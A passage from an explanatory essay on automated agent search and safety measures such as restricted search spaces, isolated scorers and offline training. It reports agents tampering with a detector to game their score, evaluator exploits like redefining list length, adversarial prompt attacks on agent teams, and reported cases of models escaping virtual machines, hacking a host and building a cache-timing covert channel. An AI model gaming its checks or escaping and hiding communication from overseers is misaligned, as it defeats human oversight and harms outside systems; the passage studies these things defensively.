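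Over 150 rounds, one lineage reduced the false claims and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two changes without solving the problem. It altered the records that the detector relied on, against its instructions, so the detector no longer flagged the false claims. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking. They had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found that hacking was more common when the agents could see it.

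A search that keeps the highest-scoring agent would choose the one that defeated the detector over the one that mostly did the job. The chosen agent is also harder to catch in use than an architecture that leaks the answer. Such an architecture fails when it has to write new text, but the agent would go on writing code, and its users would have lost the only warning that its test reports might be false.

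It is unclear whether the agent was trying to cheat. A comment in its new code describes the change as a move to a more structured format, which could have been ordinary tidying. Either way, any edit that stops the detector from working gets a high score, and high scorers get more chances to produce offspring. Hiding the detector makes a deliberate attack harder, but the search can still reward an edit that disables it by accident. The weakness was that agents could edit code that was part of the measurement.

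### Changing the way changes are made

The Darwin Gödel Machine still has one fixed step, in which each parent agent follows a human-written prompt to study its logs and choose an improvement. The method also depends on testing agents on coding, because an agent that learned to write better poems would not become better at editing its own program.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines a task agent and a meta agent in one editable program. The task agent does the assigned work, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including its own code. The meta agent's first instruction is simply to modify any part of the code, but it cannot change the evaluator, the test data or the language model.

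The researchers ran the system on two tasks at once. In one, agents predicted whether a conference had accepted a given paper. In the other, they wrote reward functions for training a four-legged robot and were scored on how well the trained robot performed. The table shows median results on held-out tests over five runs of 100 rounds each.

| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
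| First agent, before any search | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as built for coding | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The first agent scored zero on papers because its answers had the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning to use the right one. Hyperagents did not do significantly better than the hand-adapted system, but it didn't need to be adapted by hand. It also did well on an unfamiliar robot task. During the search, agents had written rewards for walking, while the test asked for a reward that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The evolved agents almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while agents from the hand-adapted system often wrote rewards that only made it stand tall.

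The paper score shows how much depends on the choice of data. It measures agreement with past decisions, so a high score means that an agent can predict what reviewers decided. Zhang and colleagues point out that such an agent will reproduce any bias in those decisions, and that the score does not measure the quality of a review.

Without being asked, the meta agents also built programs to track scores across generations and a lasting memory for notes on what had worked. One note recorded that a change had overcorrected an overly harsh agent, and the next version accepted 94% of papers. Drexler wanted to keep memory separate from task performance, but this search added lasting memory even though memory was not part of the score.

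In a preliminary experiment, agents could also rewrite the rule that picks parents. Starting from random choice, they soon wrote versions of a standard method for balancing promising options against untried ones. Average test scores were 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the agents' rules and 0.532 with the rule people had designed, but the differences were not statistically significant.

### How well agents build agents

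The agents in these searches improved on simple starting points, which is easier than matching the work of experienced engineers. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, June 2026), a benchmark, tested commercial and open coding agents as designers in competition mathematics, graduate-level science, competitive programming, software repair and long command-line tasks.

Each designer had to deliver a program that would use a weaker language model to solve hidden test problems. The designer had 12 or 24 hours, a limited number of calls to the weaker model, and a service that scored its attempts on practice problems.

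Only five of the 39 combinations of designer and domain beat the average of the human-built agents. Claude models were the designers in four of these and DeepSeek-v4-Pro in the fifth. Results also varied widely between runs. In a third of the combinations, the standard deviation over three runs was above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at most 0.053 for the human-built agents. In science, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6's programs scored 0.565, 0.585 and 0. Several zeros in the benchmark came from programs that ran out of time without saving the answers they already had.

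The best programs were simple. For questions with a definite answer, they sampled several solutions and took a majority vote. For software repair and command-line tasks, they ran a short loop with a few tools. Designers that worked longer between calls to the scoring service tended to do better, but the number of calls hardly mattered.

The gap to human designs may not last. On software repair, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.609, compared with 0.443 for Opus 4.6. On command-line tasks it scored 0.393, compared with 0.326 for the best human-built agent. All the models in the benchmark date from the first half of 2026 or earlier.

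An auditing agent flagged five of the 117 runs for cheating. In these runs, the designers had tried to get around the rules, in one case by trying to get answers they were not supposed to see. None of these attempts raised a test score, because the answers and the scoring program were in a separate container that the designers could not enter. The Darwin Gödel Machine's detector had no such protection. Even a trustworthy test score, however, measures only how well the finished program works, not how the designer behaved while writing it.

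Lu and colleagues also checked the auditor on a task that designers could hardly complete honestly, because the researchers withheld the access key that the finished program needed to call its language model. Seven of eight runs broke the rules, and the auditor's verdict matched a human's in all eight. When the researchers had asked models to find and exploit weaknesses in the benchmark, the models almost always refused. A model's refusal to cheat on request is therefore weak evidence of what it will do when cheating is the easiest way to finish a task.

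### An adversary in the score

Hu and colleagues scored their agents only on performance and left other objectives, such as cost and robustness, to later work. *MaMa* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) added safety under attack as an objective. It searches over designs for a team of agents, including each agent's instructions and tools and which agents may communicate.

1. A designer, running on GPT-5.1, proposes a team.
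2. An adversary, running on another model, picks one agent, overwrites its instructions and tries to make the team do harm. It gets 25 attempts and learns from the most successful ones.
3. The designer sees the five most harmful attacks and revises a team from its archive.

The score of a team a is

q(a) + η · s(a′),

where q = the quality of its normal work, a′ = the team under attack, s = its safety, and η = the weight of safety, which the researchers set to 1. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game: one player commits to a choice and the other responds to it.

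Judge models rated quality and safety from 1 to 5. The starting teams already had standard safeguards, such as giving each agent only the tools it needs. The table shows safety ratings, and those in the attacked columns are averages over the five worst attacks.

| Setting | Starting team, no attack | Starting team, attacked | MaMa team, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
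| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
| Code generation | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

The quality of normal work stayed about the same in travel planning and rose in the other three settings. The winning teams often need at least three agents for an action, with one to order it, another to draft it and a third to approve it, so a single corrupted agent has to fool the others.

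These ratings come from the same kind of judge that guided the search, so tests with other measures are more convincing. In one test, the adversary had to cause a particular harmful action, and fixed rules determined whether it had succeeded. Its success rate fell from 56% to 17% in travel planning and from 47% to 25% in code generation. In another test, attackers hid instructions in the results that tools return. Their success rate fell from 21% to under 1% in travel planning but stayed at about 10% in code generation.

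This is good evidence that a search can make agents safer when safety is part of the score. But s covers only the attacks that the adversary found in 25 attempts, and the worst possible attack may do more harm. Most teams stayed safe with up to three corrupted agents but often became much less safe with more. Designing the personal assistant for three corrupted agents from the start lowered its quality from 3.4 to 1.5 and raised its safety only from 4.0 to 4.2. Adding the two ratings also lets higher quality make up for lower safety, so a team rated 5 for quality and 3 for safety ties with one rated 4 for both.

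The adversary can corrupt any agent in the team but not the designer, so the game offers no protection if the designer is the problem.

### Equal scores, different designers

When the designer is separate from the agent it designs, scoring whole agents gives an unusually direct guarantee of performance on the scored tasks. The search can deliver the exact program it tested, running on the same weights, whereas an architecture search often retrains its winner.

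For tasks similar to the test problems, the strength of the guarantee depends on how many problems were tested. The best agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine's run were tested on 200 SWE-bench problems. If these were a random sample, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 9.6 percentage points for one agent fixed in advance, and 14.2 points for 80 agents at once. The 30-point gain is much larger than either margin. But the agents were not fixed in advance, because each parent had read the logs of its own results. Tests on other problems are therefore better evidence, and the agent evolved on SWE-bench also solved 28.9% of Polyglot, twice the original agent's share. The guarantee covers a scaffold together with its model, so it no longer holds when a company puts a newer model into the old scaffold.

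If agents also design their successors, people need to know what an agent will build as well as what it can do. One Hyperagents experiment shows how poorly an agent's score predicts what it will build. On a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, the first agent scored 0, and so did agents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots. Zhang and colleagues then used each as a fixed designer for 50 rounds. The best agents built by the first agent still had a median score of 0, while those built by the evolved agents had a median of 0.630. Transferring only the evolved meta agent, the part that makes changes, gave 0.620, so that part accounted for nearly all of the difference.

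Two agents with the same score can thus be very different designers. The only way to measure the difference is to have them design something and score the results, which reveals only the properties the score measures. If the tests never triggered a particular safeguard, a meta agent that weakened it in every agent it built would look as good as one that left it intact.

A self-editing search can also spread a flaw more easily. Hyperagents picks parents with a probability proportional to

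σ(10(α − m)) / (1 + n),

where α = the agent's score, m = the average of the three highest scores, n = the number of working offspring it already has, and σ = the sigmoid function. Suppose two honest agents score 0.8 and a third scores 1.0 by fooling the test, and none has offspring yet. Then m is 0.867, and the third agent is 2.3 times as likely as either of the others to become the next parent. Each child lowers its parent's chances, but the child starts with no offspring and may inherit the trick. Hidden test problems do not prevent this, because the search follows the visible score until it ends. In Hu and colleagues' search, a flawed agent could mislead the meta agent through the archive, but it could not rewrite it.

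The same difficulty arose in the 1980s with EURISKO, a program that could rewrite its own rules for solving problems. Ren and colleagues recount that its success depended heavily on a user who judged the results and removed unproductive rules. A person can hardly do that for a search that produces agents faster than anyone can read them.

The mathematics experiment suggests a compromise in which developers let a designer evolve for a while, then freeze it and study it before using it further. On this task they would lose almost nothing, since the search reached 0.630 in 50 rounds with the evolved meta agent frozen, and 0.640 after 200 rounds when the agents could keep rewriting their meta agent. Developers would still have to find any flaws the designer had picked up before they froze it, and they could not locate those flaws from the scores recorded during its evolution.

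## Restricting the search space as a safety measure

A score does not reveal every flaw in a system, so engineers may try to keep flawed candidates out of the search or limit the harm the search can do. They might do this in three ways.

- A limit on expression rules out certain designs. It guards against flaws that people can define in advance, such as a layer that reads later tokens.
- A limit on access controls which files, networks and programs the search process can reach. It guards against tampering with the score and damage to outside systems.
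- A limit on effort caps the number of candidates, the number of rounds or the compute. It guards against flaws so rare that only a long search would find them.

Suppose a search improves a customer-support agent by editing only its prompt, and tests every version on real customers. Restricting the search to prompts doesn't stop a bad version from promising refunds that the company won't pay. Testing on simulated customers would protect real ones during the search, but the agent might still make such promises when it is later used with the winning prompt. Stopping the search after 20 versions helps only if prompts that lead to these promises are rare.

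Limiting how many candidates a search can test is a weak safeguard unless the flaw is very rare. Suppose 0.5% of candidates reach the top score through a flaw. A search that draws candidates at random can test only two of them to keep the chance of finding a flawed one below 1%. If the flaw occurs once in 100,000 candidates, the search can test about 1,000. A designer that learns from its results may find a flawed candidate much sooner. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one line of agents defeated the detector after two changes.

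### A space in which every candidate improves

A limit on expression is most convincing when a proof covers every design it allows. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (Lu, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) describes a search of this kind over learning rules for reinforcement learning. The proof comes from *Mirror Learning* (Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster, 2022), which gives a template for such rules. At each update, the agent looks for the new policy π that maximises

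average of A(s, a) − average of D(π | s),

where A(s, a) = the advantage of action a in state s, meaning how much more reward it brings than the agent's old policy would on average, and D = the drift function, a penalty for changing the policy. The agent may consider only policies in a neighbourhood of the old one, which the designer also chooses. A valid drift function meets two conditions:

1. It is zero if the policy stays the same, and never negative.
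2. Its slope is zero at the old policy, so very small changes cost almost nothing.

The first condition stops the agent from getting worse. Keeping the old policy makes both averages zero, so the agent changes its policy only if the average advantage is at least as large as the average drift. The second condition stops it from getting stuck. Suppose an agent chooses between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, and picks the better one with probability p. Raising p by d adds d to its average reward. With a drift of 5d², the agent maximises d − 5d² by choosing d = 0.1 at each update, so p rises from 0.5 to 1 in five updates. A drift of 2|d| meets the first condition but not the second, because the drift from any change is at least twice the gain, so p stays at 0.5.

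Kuba and colleagues proved that, with any valid drift function, the agent's expected return never falls from one update to the next and converges to the best possible return. Their template includes Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), one of the most widely used learning rules. It also offers an explanation for why an early variant of PPO worked poorly. That variant scaled its penalty up or down in jumps, which made the penalty discontinuous and so not a valid drift function. A later version with a constant scale is valid, and it worked well.

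Lu and colleagues used a search to choose the drift function, which they represented as a small neural network with the two conditions built in. The network's inputs depend on the advantage and on r, the new probability of an action divided by the old one.

- Every input contains a factor such as 1 − r or log r, which is zero when r = 1. The network adds no constants of its own, so an unchanged policy gives an output of zero.
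- The last operation subtracts 0.000001 and replaces any negative result with zero. The output is therefore never negative, and it is flat around r = 1.

Any setting of the network's weights then gives a valid drift function, so the proof still holds however the search changes them. The outer loop trained agents with slightly different versions of the network and shifted the network's weights towards the versions whose agents finished with higher returns.

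The search used a single task, a simulated four-legged robot, and started close to PPO's drift function. The resulting rule beat PPO on most of the other simulated robots without retuning. A second search started from scratch and found a much weaker rule, although the same theorem covers it. The theorem describes what happens after unlimited updates, and real training stops long before that.

The short formula that can replace the network sets the drift for an action with a positive advantage to x − 2 tanh(x/2), or zero if that is negative, where x = (r − 1)A. For an advantage of 1, the drift penalty is 0.08 for doubling the action's probability and 0.48 for tripling it. The formula performed as well as the network.

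### What the proof does not cover

The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that the agent knows the exact value of every action, and that it finds the exact maximum at each update. It also requires that the agent has some chance of sampling every state, that the neighbourhood contains every policy within some distance of the old one, and that several quantities vary continuously. Real agents estimate values from samples and take a few gradient steps on a neural network, so the guarantee holds for them only approximately. Kuba and colleagues checked the theorem on three tiny games, with one random seed per algorithm.

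Even if every assumption held, the theorem would guarantee the best return only for the reward that people or a search supplied. Mirror learning would lead the docking robot described earlier to wait next to its charging station, and meeting the theorem's assumptions more closely would make this more certain.

The theorem also does not determine which policy the agent learns when several are equally good, as in CoinRun's training levels, and the choice of drift function could affect which one it learns. Lu and colleagues found that agents trained with their discovered rule kept trying actions that looked poor, and that these agents' behaviour stayed more random than under PPO. The search produced this tendency to explore, which the proof neither required nor ruled out.

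### Few operations, many programs

The proof doesn't require a small search space. The drift network's weights can take any value, and engineers could make the network much larger without losing the guarantee, because every signal would still pass through the same final operation.

A short list of permitted operations, by contrast, guarantees very little. Choosing among five operations in six places gives the 15,625 cells of NAS-Bench-201. With 60 places, the same five operations would give about 9 × 10⁴¹ designs. In digital logic, a single operation, NAND, is enough to build any circuit. Its output is false only when both inputs are true. Feeding x into both inputs gives "not x". Feeding "x NAND y" into both inputs of a second NAND gives "x and y".

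A handful of operations, combined with memory and loops, can express any algorithm a computer can run. AutoML-Zero's search combined operations taught at school and rediscovered neural networks trained by gradient descent. Deleting a dangerous operation from the search space may therefore achieve little, because a program can rebuild it from the others. Engineers who want a guarantee have to control how operations combine, for example by capping program length, forbidding loops, or sending every result through a final check.

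Even a small space can contain bad candidates, and Skalse and colleagues' theorem for finite sets does not specify which proxy would rank the candidates safely.

### Models too limited to search

Limits on expression can apply to the trained model as well as to the designs that an outer loop considers. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, discusses such limits for mesa-optimisers, which are trained models that search for outputs or plans that do well on an internal objective. This objective may differ from the training objective. For instance, if every door in a training maze is red, a model rewarded for reaching doors might learn to look for red things.

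Training cannot produce a mesa-optimiser if the model cannot represent one. A lookup table that stores a separate answer for every input cannot be a mesa-optimiser, but it is useless for most tasks. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that milder limits would make mesa-optimisers less likely: smaller models, no memory between steps, a penalty on computing time, or a search procedure written by people, which would make a learned one less useful.

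They also suggest training each system on a narrow range of tasks, and support this with a toy model. Training supplies P bits of optimisation. Building a model that can do x bits of searching for itself costs f(x) of them, and the rest is shared among N kinds of task. Each task then benefits from

(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. Take P = 100 and f(x) = x² as an illustration. The best x is N/2, up to a maximum of 10. With two kinds of task, training should build a model that does 1 bit of searching. With ten kinds it should build one that does 5, and with 20 or more it should spend everything on the model's own search.

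Each of these limits has drawbacks, several of which the paper itself points out.

- A small model may be unable to represent the intended objective, so any mesa-optimiser that does arise will pursue only an approximation. Pressure to be compact may even favour internal search, because a general method for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze.
- A penalty on computing time discourages internal search, but it also favours simple stand-ins for the real objective, much as the relief of hunger stands in for reproductive success.
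- If people write the search procedure and the model learns only the objective, that objective may still be wrong in situations unlike the training data.
- Narrow training gives up the versatility that developers now want from a single language model.

Removing memory from a network is also of little use if its scaffold can write notes to a file, as the evolved Hyperagents programs could.

Architecture search could work against these limits. Hubinger and colleagues point out that evolution shapes a brain only through a much smaller genome, which favours compact designs and may favour learned search. They suggest that an outer loop that must produce architectures for many different problems might create a similar bottleneck.

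These ideas are all hypotheses, and the paper reports no experiments. It also notes that nobody has a general and precise definition of an optimiser, which makes it hard to check whether a limit has worked. By contrast, an engineer can verify the conditions on a drift function because they are exact. Even without any internal search, a model can have an aim in the behavioural sense used here, as Gaier and Ha's pole-balancing network did.

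### The price of a narrow space

Restrictions can also reduce performance. In *ADIAS*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared searches over agent scaffolds that differed in what the search could edit. Each search ran for ten rounds on the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table shows average scores on five tests, which included customer service, online shopping and household tasks in a text-based world.

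| Method | What the search may edit | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Human-designed agent | Nothing | 52.2 |
| SkillOpt | A document of instructions | 20.4 |
| AHE | A set of predefined components | 53.9 |
| Meta-Harness | All of the agent's code | 40.0 |
| Hyperagents | All of the code, including the part that makes changes | 62.6 |
| ADIAS | All of the agent's code | 78.4 |

SkillOpt scored zero on the household tasks, which require an agent to keep track of what it has done. SkillOpt searches only over instructions, so it could not add a memory. The human-designed agent already had one, which helps explain why it beat SkillOpt so easily. Restricting a search to instructions would probably reduce performance less if the search started from an agent with all the parts it needed.

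Wider spaces contained the best agents but were harder to search. The three methods that could edit all of the agent's code scored from 40.0 to 78.4, so the result depended heavily on how they searched. The methods also differ in other ways, so the table does not isolate the effect of width. On the household tasks, Jiang and colleagues ran each complete search three times. AHE averaged 81.1 with a standard deviation of 2.4, and Meta-Harness averaged 54.7 with a standard deviation of 19.2.

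ADIAS keeps a list of recurring failures, the repairs it has tried, and whether they worked. It changes at most three components per round and begins by looking up public information about the task. Without that information, its score on a crafting game fell from 91 to 61. These measures direct the search towards promising programs without excluding any others, so they provide no safety guarantee.

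The experiment also shows a problem with limiting search effort. On the household tasks, ADIAS reached nearly 90% on its validation problems by the second round, while Hyperagents and Meta-Harness needed more rounds to become competitive. A ten-round cap may therefore restrict some methods less than others.

ADIAS sometimes edited its own machinery, including the component that keeps the list of failures. It could not edit the evaluator, the test environment or the language model, which Jiang and colleagues kept outside its workspace.

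### Keeping the scorer out of reach

If a search can edit its own scorer, changing the scorer may be the easiest way to get a high score. Protecting the scorer's code helps but isn't always enough. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs. For each experiment, the user supplies a description of the problem, a simple first program and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve cannot modify.

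Some candidates still changed what was being measured. One mathematician reported a program that created a new type of list and redefined what its length meant. Suppose, for example, the task is to arrange as many balls as possible around a central ball of the same size, so that all touch it and none overlap. In three dimensions, the maximum is 12. The evaluation function checks the positions in a list and then gets the list's length. In Python, a program can define its own kind of list with its own rule for computing length, so a candidate could supply 12 correct positions and report a length of 100.

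In this example, part of the measurement now runs on the candidate's code, even though the evaluation function is unchanged. The scorer has to include everything its result depends on. Here, it could copy the positions into plain numbers and count them itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine's detector had a similar weakness, which the Meta-Agent Challenge avoided by isolating its scoring program.

As further safeguards, Bäuerle and colleagues gave users a critique agent that looked for known loopholes before an experiment began, and a short test run that let them inspect early results. Loopholes still appeared during longer runs, and users often had to stop an experiment, correct the evaluation function and start again. The study relies mainly on interviews and messages and doesn't report how often this happened.

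Isolating the scorer can't correct a badly chosen measure either, and people still have to choose the measure. One user wanted the fewest flat cuts that would slice every edge of a shape. A score that counted only complete solutions gave the search too little guidance. Partial credit would help, but the user warned that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing them all. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a large penalty for each missed edge.

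### Training without the internet

Limits on access also protect people outside the search. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* reports that a research model used a misconfiguration to gain limited internet access on September 2, and that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until October 1.

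OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the new arrangements. Frontier models train without live internet access. Sandboxes restrict what each model may do, virtual machines separate its programs from the underlying computer, and a further barrier cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI wants these limits to hold even against a model that persistently tries to break them, so it has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape.

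Those teams succeeded in some cases. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that they escaped from virtual machines through unknown software flaws, which OpenAI says it has disclosed and fixed. Supposedly isolated agents also found a way to communicate through a processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. One agent can change what the cache holds, and another can detect the change by timing how long something takes to load, reading a fast load as 1 and a slow load as 0. The agents had combined two ordinary operations, loading and timing, into a channel that nobody had authorised.

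Because one barrier may fail, OpenAI also monitors its models and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. OpenAI wrote in August that the security work had been very expensive and had delayed frontier research.

The restriction limits what a model can reach during training but not what it can learn. A model trained this way could still acquire a tendency to break into other systems, and its users may later give it internet access. It practises browsing on a stored copy of the web, so its good behaviour there is only indirect evidence of how it will behave on live websites.

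### Four questions about a proposed restriction

Anyone who proposes restricting the search space should be able to say which property the restriction protects, what guarantees that property, what the restriction's drawbacks are, and who can widen the space. For example, a company might let a search improve its office assistant but allow it to edit only the prompt.

The property needs to be specific enough to check. "The assistant will be safe" is too vague, but "the search cannot give the assistant new abilities" might be precise enough. Keeping all the code fixed is meant to guarantee this, but the guarantee fails if one of the assistant's existing tools can run programs, because a new prompt could then tell the assistant to write whatever code it lacks. The company would have to remove that tool or restrict what it can run.

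The company can estimate how much the rule limits performance by running a wider search in isolation and comparing the results. If the wider search does much better, the company will be under pressure to relax the rule, so it matters more who may relax it. OpenAI has kept that decision for itself. It plans to train without the internet until better safeguards justify wider access, but according to Engadget it has not said what those safeguards would be. For the office assistant, the rule may be a single line in a settings file, and if the assistant can edit that file, it can widen its own search space.
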